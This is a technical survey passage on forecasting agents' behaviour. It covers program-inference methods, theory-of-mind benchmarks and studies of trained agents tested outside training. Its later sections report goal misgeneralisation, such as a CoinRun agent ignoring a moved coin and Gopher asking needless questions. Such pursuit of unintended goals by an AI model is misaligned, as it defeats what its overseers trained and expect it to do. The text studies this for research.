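1. A language model reads a record of what the agent observed and did, and writes 30 short Python programs that could have produced it. The prompt tells the language model to assume that the agent follows fixed rules, even if it really plans or acts partly at random.
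2. Each program starts with a prior probability based on how probable the language model found its text. Long texts usually have lower probabilities, so short programs start with an advantage.
3. ROTE replaces programs that match hardly any of the recorded actions.
4. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each program.
5. The programs vote on the agent's next action, with votes weighted by probability.

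The update in step 4 works as it does in inverse planning, except that the program, rather than the Boltzmann rule, gives the probability of each recorded action. A program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it would choose and divides ε equally among the others, so one wrong prediction doesn't eliminate it. If there are six actions and ε is 0.1, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one a factor of 0.02. Getting 18 of 20 actions right instead of 15 then multiplies a program's likelihood by 45³, or about 91,000. A short record can therefore be enough to identify the best candidate program, though the right program may not be among the candidates.

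ROTE takes time to write its programs but runs them quickly. So it is slower than cloning for a single prediction, but much faster than other methods based on language models for a long series of predictions.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated environments. The first is a ten-by-ten grid with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent can move in four directions, stay put, or pick up and drop blocks. The researchers wrote ten programs to act as agents. Seven patrolled in patterns such as clockwise around the walls, and the other three moved between blocks or transported them. The researchers also asked ten people to act out the same ten behaviours as they understood them. The second environment is a household simulator called Partnr, in which agents based on language models do chores such as tidying toys. The task in Partnr was to predict which of 19 tools the agent would use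 next, but not which object it would use the tool on.

The table compares ROTE with two alternatives. One asks a language model for the agent's next action. The other, AutoToM, is an inverse planner that uses a language model to propose possible goals and beliefs. The figures are percentages of correct predictions with each method's best settings, and the last column shows the rate expected from choosing an action at random.

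| Agents and task | ROTE | Asking a language model | AutoToM | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten actions | 52 | 34 | 20 | 17 |
| People, next ten actions | 33 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Household agents, next tool | 54 | 33 | 5 | 5 |

ROTE also predicted significantly better than cloning in all three settings. On the grid, it did so even though the cloned network trained on about 900 recordings of the scripted agents and ROTE was given only the first 20 steps of the run it had to predict.

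The comparison with inverse planning is less informative. AutoToM did no better than random choice on people and household agents, and with two of the three language models it scored zero in every setting. It probably often failed to produce a usable prediction, since even random choice would have scored above zero. The language models were also small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. ROTE clearly beat this version of inverse planning with these language models, but the result is weak evidence of how a working inverse planner would have done.

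Asking a language model directly can work well in other tasks. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) had a version of GPT-3.5 predict how much people would trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail. Without any training on such data, it had an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.159 for a model built for the purpose. But the language models they tested did worse when a task required spatial or numerical reasoning, as predicting movements on a grid does.

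ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as 25 human volunteers did. It tended to do better than the volunteers on repetitive behaviour, such as moving up and down, but did worse when the player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test favoured ROTE, which looks for programs, because the players were acting out behaviours that the researchers had first written as programs. People who chose their own aims might have been harder for it to predict.

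In the transfer test, ROTE inferred programs from 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, then used them unchanged to predict the agent's next ten actions in a different grid. It was less accurate than in the original grid but significantly more accurate than all the other methods, including cloning. A rule such as "follow the wall anticlockwise" works in any grid, whereas a clone may have learned which way the agent turns at particular places.

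The new grid was a new state for the observer, but the agents followed the same code in both grids. The effects of their actions, their options and what they could gain all stayed the same. The test therefore shows that programs transfer well when the agent is a fixed program. It does not show what would happen with an agent that abandons its routine when the routine stops working, which is where an inferred goal should help most.

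When Jha and colleagues forced every program to be a finite state machine, which switches between a fixed set of modes according to simple rules, predictions of scripted agents got only slightly worse, but predictions of household agents got much worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that traditional inverse planning might suit household agents better. Even without this restriction, ROTE's programs could be crude. One published example for the household simulator selects exploration whenever it is possible, whatever the chore.

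### Reconstructing programs that play games

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a harder version of the same problem. The target is one of 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and a game of competing snakes. A language model watches 20 games in each of five rounds, then submits a single program meant to choose the same actions as the target. The score is the average distance between the two programs' actions in games the model hasn't seen. If the target bets 100 chips, a bet of 90 counts as a small error and folding as a large one.

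Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starting program and the target. How well a target played had almost no effect on how hard it was to copy. One hypothesis from GPT-5 was that a snake avoids unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and moves vertically when two moves are equally good. Inferring the snake's goals might have predicted the first two behaviours, but would not have revealed the preference for vertical moves.

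Rahmani and colleagues also tried a version of ROTE's method, with five candidate programs and one round of observation. It did worse than repeated revision with both models that could run it. With GPT-5, the average distance was 0.23, compared with 0.15 for revision. This suggests that checking a hypothesis against new behaviour and correcting it works better than choosing among first guesses, although the test wasn't a close replication, since ROTE normally uses 30 programs and a vote among them.

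The models could also design opponents to draw out informative behaviour from the target. This reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15, but made almost no difference on average for two weaker models. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that would survive for a long time so the target would encounter more varied positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

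Finally, the researchers gave the reconstructed programs to models that had to beat the target. Every model won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and more often still with the target's real code. Weaker models gained the most. A partly correct prediction can therefore be useful even when its errors don't happen to cancel, as they did in the merging task. Fixed programs are an easy case, though, because they don't adapt to an opponent that has learned to predict them.

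### Pedestrians who think a place is closed

None of these comparisons had a goal-based model that worked well and was scored on its predictions of unfamiliar agents. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It uses simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The predictor receives part of a route, usually with some of the same pedestrian's earlier routes, and predicts the destination.

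An inverse planner started from how often the pedestrian had visited each place and applied the Boltzmann rule to each step of the current route. Several neural networks learned from 2,040 routes by 15 other pedestrians. One of them had to infer the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predict the destination from only these and the current route. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for new pedestrians whose patterns of false belief were absent from the training data.

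| Predictor | After a quarter of the route | After half | After three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited place | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Inverse planner | 29.8 | 39.8 | 58.3 |
| Network, current route only | 10.4 | 27.5 | 41.0 |
| Network, with earlier routes | 15.4 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| The same, also trained to report preferences and beliefs | 17.5 | 28.8 | 40.9 |
| Network that predicts through preferences and beliefs | 17.3 | 38.0 | 52.3 |

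The planner did best at every stage, and the network with a similar structure came second from the halfway point. Halfway along the route, however, the planner had an advantage only with unfamiliar pedestrians. When the pedestrians were familiar but their beliefs were new, the two models were about level, with the network at 34.4% and the planner at 34.0%.

The simulation suited the planner, however, because the planner had the map and the pedestrians took nearly the shortest path to their destination, as it assumed. The structured network also had an advantage, because it trained on the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs, which nobody would have for real people.

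When Doering and colleagues removed the inferred beliefs from their network, it predicted destinations about as well as before, for both familiar and new pedestrians, whereas removing the preferences made it much worse. The network was also poor at identifying which places a pedestrian believed to be closed, which fits Starace's finding that an agent's actions make its goals easier to infer than its beliefs. But including beliefs let the researchers test what the network would predict if a pedestrian believed something else, which they could not do with networks that have no separate estimate of beliefs. When they changed the estimate so that the pedestrian believed its destination was closed, the predicted probability of that destination usually fell.

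## Theory-of-mind benchmarks

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and goals to them. Psychologists test young children for it with short scenes. In the Sally-Anne test, a character leaves an object in one place, someone moves it while the character isn't looking, and the child has to say where the character thinks it is. Researchers have turned scenes like this into benchmarks for machines.

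Some of these benchmarks only require a system to name a goal or a belief. Others show it an agent in a few situations and then test what it expects the same agent to do in a different one. The second kind is more relevant to forecasting, because a system can be good at naming goals and still predict behaviour badly.

### How people infer goals

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning as an account of human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched an animated "alien" move through a maze with three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each goal. In the second, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien walk to a goal up to four times, and after each walk rated which of two paths it was more likely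 to take from a new starting point.

The researchers compared these ratings with four models. Three were inverse planners, which differed in whether the alien had one fixed goal, could change its goal on the way, or could make a stop before reaching its final goal. The fourth was a simple rule that used only the alien's latest step and predicted that its goal was whatever lay in that direction. The table shows each model's correlation with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

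| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Goal with a stop | Latest step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Name an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a path from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

People paid attention to the routes the alien didn't take. When it walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, they thought it unlikely that the alien wanted the goal just beyond the gap. The simple rule can't capture that inference, but it still did almost as well as the best planner at identifying the current goal, because an agent's latest step usually points the same way as the rest of its path.

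The simple rule did much worse at predicting a path from a new starting point. Like the changing-goal model, it counted each earlier detour as a change of goal, so both predicted more arbitrary changes. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. Only the model that allowed for a stop could predict that an alien that had repeatedly passed through the same unmarked spot would go there again.

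No single planner fitted people best in all three experiments, and the best-fitting value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5. The results therefore support inverse planning in general more than any particular version of it.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also covers inferences about beliefs. In one scene, a hungry student leaves the office and sees a Korean food truck, walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

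Their model describes an agent that sees only what is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs from what it sees, and plans based on those beliefs. Over 73 scenes, its output correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with their ratings of what the student believed. When the researchers assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A formula that used only cues from the student's movements, with ten weights fitted to people's answers, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62).

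The researchers made 78 scenes and left out five in which the student's behaviour didn't fit a rational agent. Participants also never had to predict what the student would do next. In a second experiment, they inferred the locations of three unseen food carts from someone's path, and the full model's inferences again matched theirs closely, with a correlation of 0.91. These results are good evidence of how people interpret behaviour they have already seen, but weaker evidence of how well they predict behaviour.

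### A network that learns about agents

An inverse planner needs someone to write down how agents see, believe and plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a neural network, ToMnet, that instead learns to predict agents from examples. One part turns recordings of an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers that summarises its character, and another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current maze. The network combines these summaries with the current state to predict the agent's next action, as well as which object it will take and where it will go.

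ToMnet is an input–output model, since nothing in its design refers to goals. Unlike an ordinary cloned policy, it trains on many agents, so it can make reasonable predictions about a new agent from little of that agent's behaviour. In one experiment, each agent planned the best route to its favourite among four objects. From a single route, ToMnet could predict which object the agent would head for in a new maze. When the researchers limited the character summary to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object got similar summaries, although the training data didn't include their preferences.

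Rabinowitz and colleagues also used ToMnet to predict the behaviour of AI systems. They trained 240 small agents by reinforcement learning, used half of them to train ToMnet and kept the other half for testing. Some agents were blind, some could see their surroundings but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet had to infer each agent's kind from its behaviour. It correctly predicted that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall and then turn, and that agents without memory would take whatever object they came across. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, which explored by keeping to the wall on the left or on the right.

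The researchers then tried a version of the Sally-Anne test. The objects in the maze sometimes swapped places, and an agent that didn't see the swap would go back to where its favourite object had been. ToMnet, which could see the whole maze, predicted this mistake, even when its training data contained no swaps. It was less precise about how far the agents could see, and overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

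The test agents were new to ToMnet, but they came from the same training process as its training agents and differed only in their random seeds. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, ToMnet's predictions got worse when the agents came from a different family than those in its training data. Training on both families solved the problem. So to predict a new AI system's behaviour this way, an observer would need recordings of many similar systems, and the predictions could fail if the new system was unlike all of them.

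### AGENT

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, compared an inverse planner with a version of ToMnet on 3D animations. A system first watches one or more videos of an agent, then rates how surprising a new video of the same agent is. The test videos come in pairs, one in which the agent behaves as expected and one in which it doesn't. The system is right if it rates the unexpected video as more surprising, so guessing would give 50%. There are four scenarios:

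- In *goal preferences*, the agent has always chosen one object over another, and the objects or obstacles then change.
- In *action efficiency*, the agent has jumped over an obstacle or gone round it, and the obstacle then disappears or changes.
- In *unobserved constraints*, the agent takes a curved path behind a screen, which then falls to show whether there was an obstacle.
- In *cost–reward trade-offs*, the agent has crossed harder obstacles for one object than for another, and then has to choose between them.

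The planner rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator and infers how much the agent values each object and how much effort each kind of movement takes. It then plans a path and measures how far the agent's actual path differs from it. The network learns to predict the path from examples. Each scenario includes several types of scene, and the researchers tested both predictors on types or whole scenarios left out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of pairs each predictor got right.

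| Scenario | One person | Network: familiar | Network: new type | Network: new scenario | Planner: familiar | Planner: new type | Planner: new scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 95 | 84 | 75 | 71 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Action efficiency | 91 | 98 | 66 | 65 | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Unobserved constraints | 92 | 89 | 69 | 73 | 90 | 86 | 87 |
| Cost–reward trade-offs | 87 | 89 | 48 | 75 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
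| All | 91 | 90 | 65 | 71 | 96 | 94 | 94 |

The network was about as accurate as a person on familiar types of scene, but its accuracy fell by 19 to 25 percentage points on new types, while the planner's fell by two. In one type of scene, the unexpected video shows the agent passing through a wall. A network that hadn't trained on this type got only 5% of the pairs right, so it nearly always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than avoiding it.

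Some of the network's success on familiar scenes also came from relying on a shortcut, the same kind of mistake the brake-light network made. In two types of goal-preference scene, the object behind the harder obstacle was always the one the agent didn't want. The network got 100% of these right by predicting that the agent would avoid the harder obstacle, whichever object it had preferred before. In the two types without this cue, the network scored 57% and 67%.

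Even when the planner had the right goal, it sometimes predicted the wrong path. It misjudged how much effort jumping took the agent, and predicted that the agent would walk round a low wall that the agent in fact jumped over.

Shu and colleagues point out that the planner needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene and a built-in model of physics. In these tests, both predictors received the true positions of everything, but only the planner had a physics model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of inferring goals. A network with built-in information about how walls block movement might have lost less accuracy in new scenes.

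### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) is a harder test of generalisation that uses simple shapes moving around a flat grid. A system watches eight trials with an agent and then has to pick the unexpected one of two outcomes. The training data contain 28,000 episodes, but no training task is the same as a test task. For example, some training episodes show an agent repeatedly choosing between two objects right next to it, and others show an agent finding its way to a single object. In the test, the agent has to find its way to one of two objects, so the system must combine what it learned from both kinds of episode.

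The researchers tested two cloned policies, one of which used a recurrent network (which processes a sequence step by step), and a network that predicts the next frame of the video. All three summarised the eight trials much as ToMnet did. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues later tested an inverse planner in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). The table shows the percentage of pairs each got right on six of the tests.

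| What the system should expect | Inverse planner | Cloned policy | Cloned policy, recurrent | Video predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its favourite object to a new place | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| A different agent may not share the preference | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| The agent may take the other object if its favourite is out of reach | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
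| The agent drops a detour it no longer needs | 94.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| An agent that made pointless detours may make more | 96.6 | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks the object | 99.7 | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The first row poses the same problem as the example of the cheese in the corridor. The agent's favourite object was in roughly the same place throughout the eight trials, and then the two objects swapped places. The simpler cloned policy scored well below chance because it predicted that the agent would return to the old place. The other two networks mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of its preferences.

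The fourth row goes against Baker and colleagues' expectation that predictors built from states and actions would fail when an obstacle moves. The networks' training data included thousands of agents navigating around differently placed barriers, so the networks could learn how routes depend on barriers. An input–output model can therefore handle a change that is new for a particular agent if its training data includes enough other agents dealing with similar changes. But the networks overgeneralised, predicting efficient routes even for agents that had wandered for no reason.

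Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a planner that learns which objects each agent tends to choose and how efficiently it moves (its β). At first, the planner treats every object as equally likely to be chosen. If the agent has clearly chosen the same one of two objects eight times, the planner estimates the chance that it will do so again as (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. If the favourite is out of reach, the planner removes it from the options and rescales the other probabilities. When a new agent appears, the planner starts again. An outcome counts as surprising if it requires a large change in the inferred goal or efficiency, or if the planner can't explain the movement at all.

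The planner's near-perfect scores depend partly on what its designers built into it. Its goals are always objects and never places, so it couldn't make the cloned policy's mistake. The researchers also tuned how it turns surprise into a rating, using 220 artificial episodes that resembled the test and included implausible behaviour. The networks were trained only on plausible behaviour, and their input was video frames, whereas the planner received exact positions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach takes more design work, which gets harder as environments and goals become more realistic.

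### Agents that are rational by design

In both benchmarks, a program gave each agent its preferences and then moved it along a sensible route. This favoured the inverse planner, as in the pedestrian simulation. Gandhi and colleagues included agents that move inefficiently, but a system passes that test by no longer expecting them to be efficient, without having to predict what they will do instead.

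Scoring by pairs is also an easier test than forecasting. A predictor gets full marks if the expected video is closer to its prediction than the unexpected one, even if both are far from it. So a score of 96% doesn't mean the predictor would predict the agent's next action correctly 96% of the time.

The agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning were more like real AI systems. They were competent but not optimal, and they had habits no one had designed, such as following walls. The study didn't include an inverse planner, so we can't tell which method would have predicted them better. A planner that assumed every agent could see the maze would have expected a blind agent to walk straight to its favourite object. To avoid this error, its designers would have had to consider that an agent might be blind.

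The program that controls the benchmark agents also keeps their goals fixed when their surroundings change. The planner's high scores in new scenes therefore do not show how well it would predict a trained system whose goal might not carry over to new situations.

### Language models

Many theory-of-mind benchmarks now test language models with questions about stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) lists nine benchmarks for machine theory of mind, including AGENT, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and MMToM-QA (Jin et al., 2024), which uses video as well as text. Stories are harder than mazes for an inverse planner because they don't come with a map or a list of possible goals.

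*AutoToM* (2025) describes a way to build the planner automatically for each question. The method has to decide which mental states matter, which moments in the story are relevant, and what the possible goals or beliefs are. It works in a loop:

1. It proposes a model of the agent, which might include only a goal, or also what the agent has seen and believes.
2. It uses Bayesian inverse planning with this model to estimate the goal or belief that the question is about.
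3. It uses the result to adjust the model, and repeats the inference.

In the story of the hungry student, a model without beliefs can't explain why the student walks behind the building, and adding beliefs would solve the problem. The method removes much of the manual work that inverse planning usually requires. But it is built to infer mental states and did poorly in the tests of ROTE, so it is unclear how well it can predict actions.

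*SimpleToM* (2024) tested this difference directly in language models, using short stories in which someone lacks information that the reader has. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model could be asked whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, what the shopper will do next, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. If the model understands that the shopper doesn't know, it should predict that the shopper will pay for the milk.

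*SimpleToM* found that the leading models of 2024 were much better at identifying what a character knew than at using this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. Performance also varied greatly between kinds of story. A predictor may therefore represent the right mental state but fail to use it. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so the result does not show how large the gap is today. Even so, anyone using a language model to forecast behaviour should test its predictions of actions rather than rely on its answers about beliefs and goals.

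The characters in these stories are also people. A language model may predict a shopper well because it has read many descriptions of people shopping, without reasoning from the shopper's beliefs. It will have read much less about what a coding agent does when a test it was told to pass turns out to be impossible.

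## Trained agents tested outside their training environments

In most theory-of-mind benchmarks, a program gives each agent a goal and keeps it fixed when the scene changes. But reinforcement learning rewards an agent for what it does in its training environments, which doesn't determine what the agent will pursue elsewhere. To find out, researchers have trained agents in one set of environments and observed them in another.

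### Agents and devices

They first need a way to decide whether a goal describes the agent's behaviour at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a moving object. A *device* responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it, and an *agent* heads for a goal. The probability that the object is an agent is

P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

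M_agent is the probability of the observed path averaged over all the goals considered, and M_device is its probability averaged over all the devices. The formula assumes the two descriptions were equally probable before the path was observed.

In their example, a triangle moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on the kind of cell it faces and its last move. There are 24 combinations of cell and last move, with four possible moves for each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, but makes some other move with probability ε.

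Averaging over all the devices, or over all values of ε, gives the same result as forecasting one move at a time and multiplying the probabilities. If the triangle has met a combination n times and always made the same move, the device description gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. If k of the triangle's n moves so far have been efficient for a certain goal, the agent description gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next move will be efficient, split equally if several moves are equally good. The device description needs a separate rule for each combination, while the agent description needs only one goal and an estimate of how reliably the triangle pursues it.

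The table shows the results for five paths. Each figure is the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |
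| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The researchers chose these paths themselves, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't test it on a trained system. The fourth row shows how much the answer depends on the hypotheses the observer allows. The triangle looks like a device if agents must keep the same goal, and like an agent if they can change it. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability.

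The method also doesn't depend on how the object works inside. One network in the Go program AlphaGo can play well by responding directly to the board, without searching ahead. Mechanically it is a device, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

### The misplaced coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this comparison to separate two ways a trained agent can fail in a new environment. It may lose its skills and do nothing sensible, or it may stay competent but pursue something other than the intended goal, which is *goal misgeneralisation*. They define goal misgeneralisation as having happened if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description.

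Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

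Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

"Move right" and "go to the end wall" both describe this behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The agent's *critic*, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, produced its highest estimates just before the wall, and these hardly changed when the coin was removed. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

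They found similar failures in other games:

- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. It kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.
- An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

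*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes cases from other settings. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected penalties. The language model Gopher was shown examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, it still asked a needless question first. A rule such as "ask, then answer" would describe this behaviour as well as any goal.

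### Goals inferred after the test

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition with scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The formula gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent. It gave 7% for a path that was random until it met a memorised route. In CoinRun they had to identify the goal by judgement, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

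The definition uses the agent's behaviour in the new environment to decide whether the agent has a goal and what that goal is, so it can classify a failure only after it has happened. As in the corridor with the cheese, the agent's earlier behaviour fitted both "get the coin" and "move right", and an observer who assumed that the agent wanted what its trainers rewarded would have made the wrong forecast.

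The permeable wall experiment came closer to testing a forecast. Earlier runs had suggested that the agent's goal was to move right, which implied that it would continue past the wall, and that prediction could have been wrong.

Langosco and colleagues describe in advance the kind of wrong goal to expect. It must correlate with the reward in training, and it will probably be easier to learn than the intended goal, because it involves simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Collecting keys fits this description, since it gives the agent more frequent feedback than a rarer event would. But several wrong goals usually meet these conditions, so an observer still has to guess which one a particular agent will learn.

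### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to find an object in randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes. The training objects, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, varied in colour and shape. Some agents had one training stage and others had two, with a different goal object in each. For some agents, the maze also contained a second object that earned no reward.

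They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal, made 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 times with each pair.

Nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system for rating chess players:

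P(agent reaches A before B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

V_A and V_B are the objects' scores. A lead of 100 points implies a probability of 64%. The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

So most of an agent's choices fit a single ranking of the objects. But the scores came from the agent's behaviour in the test mazes, and the objects in the held-out pairs also appeared in other pairs. The result shows that a few observations outside training can predict others of the same kind, but not that an observer could have predicted the ranking from behaviour in training.

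In these rankings, shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour mattered more in the study with the yellow gem and the red line. Both studies trained convolutional networks with the same algorithm, yet an observer who generalised from either one would have been wrong about the other.

Earlier goals also affected what agents valued after training on new ones. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than it had before the second stage, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

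*Latent policy gradients*, the method that Brown and Young propose, predicts these effects by simulating training with ten numbers in place of a network with 4.8 million weights. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ones and zeros marking the object's features, and w is the list of ten numbers, which changes during training. S is a table that sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning to value one feature affects the others. The Boltzmann rule turns values into choices, and reaching neither object has a value of zero.

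In a stage with a single object, each training step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

where σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)) is the predicted probability that the agent reaches its goal, and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The first factor raises the goal's value until it reaches 1/τ, and then learning stops. The factor Sᵀφ directs the change to the features of the goal object and any features linked to them. If training continues until learning stops, the result is

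w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v_old) Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

where v_old is the value of the goal object before the stage begins.

Suppose, for example, that the agent learns all features equally fast, that the features don't affect each other, and that 1/τ is 1.4. The table shows the value of each feature after training.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
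| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

When the second stage starts, a red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Only another 0.7 remains to be learned, and the two features share it. Red therefore gains value, the cross gains less than it would have on its own, and the diamond loses nothing. The trained agents showed the same effects. In the full model, features differ in strength, so the cross gains about two thirds of any increase it shares with red.

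Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers (S, τ and a starting value for w) to the observed choices of some agents, then predicted the choices of others from their training histories alone. In the harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and predicted the preferences of agents with two. The table gives the average error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

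| Predictor | Held-out training histories | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Treats both stages as simultaneous | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

In the harder test, the model's error was about half that of a predictor that assigned equal probabilities. What agents learned in the first stage clearly mattered, because the predictor that ignored it did much worse. The order of the stages mattered less than the example might suggest. The model could still be improved, since scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had a lower error of 0.092, although they were tested on the same choices they were fitted to.

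The comparison shows that training history contains useful information about preferences. It does not show whether a goal-based model predicts better than copying the agents' behaviour, because none of the alternatives was fitted to recordings of the agents in their training mazes, as a cloned policy or an inverse planner would be. Another useful comparison would have been with a neural network that learned to predict choices from training histories without assuming that agents assign values to objects.

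The situations were new to the agents, but the predictor had already seen other agents choose between the same pairs of objects. Like the network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to predict new agents, this predictor needs data from many similar systems. Each training history produced only one agent, so the results don't show how much preferences vary between agents with the same history. The method has not been tried on longer training sequences or outside these mazes.

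### Measures of goal-directedness

An observer might hope to find out beforehand whether a system is the kind that a goal-based model will predict well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a measure called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a given goal, it considers the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success. These policies follow a version of the Boltzmann rule, with a different β for each level. For a single decision with n possible actions,

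MEG = max over β of the average of [ log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

The average is over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes. MEG therefore measures how much better than random guessing an observer can predict the system's actions from the goal, with the best choice of β.

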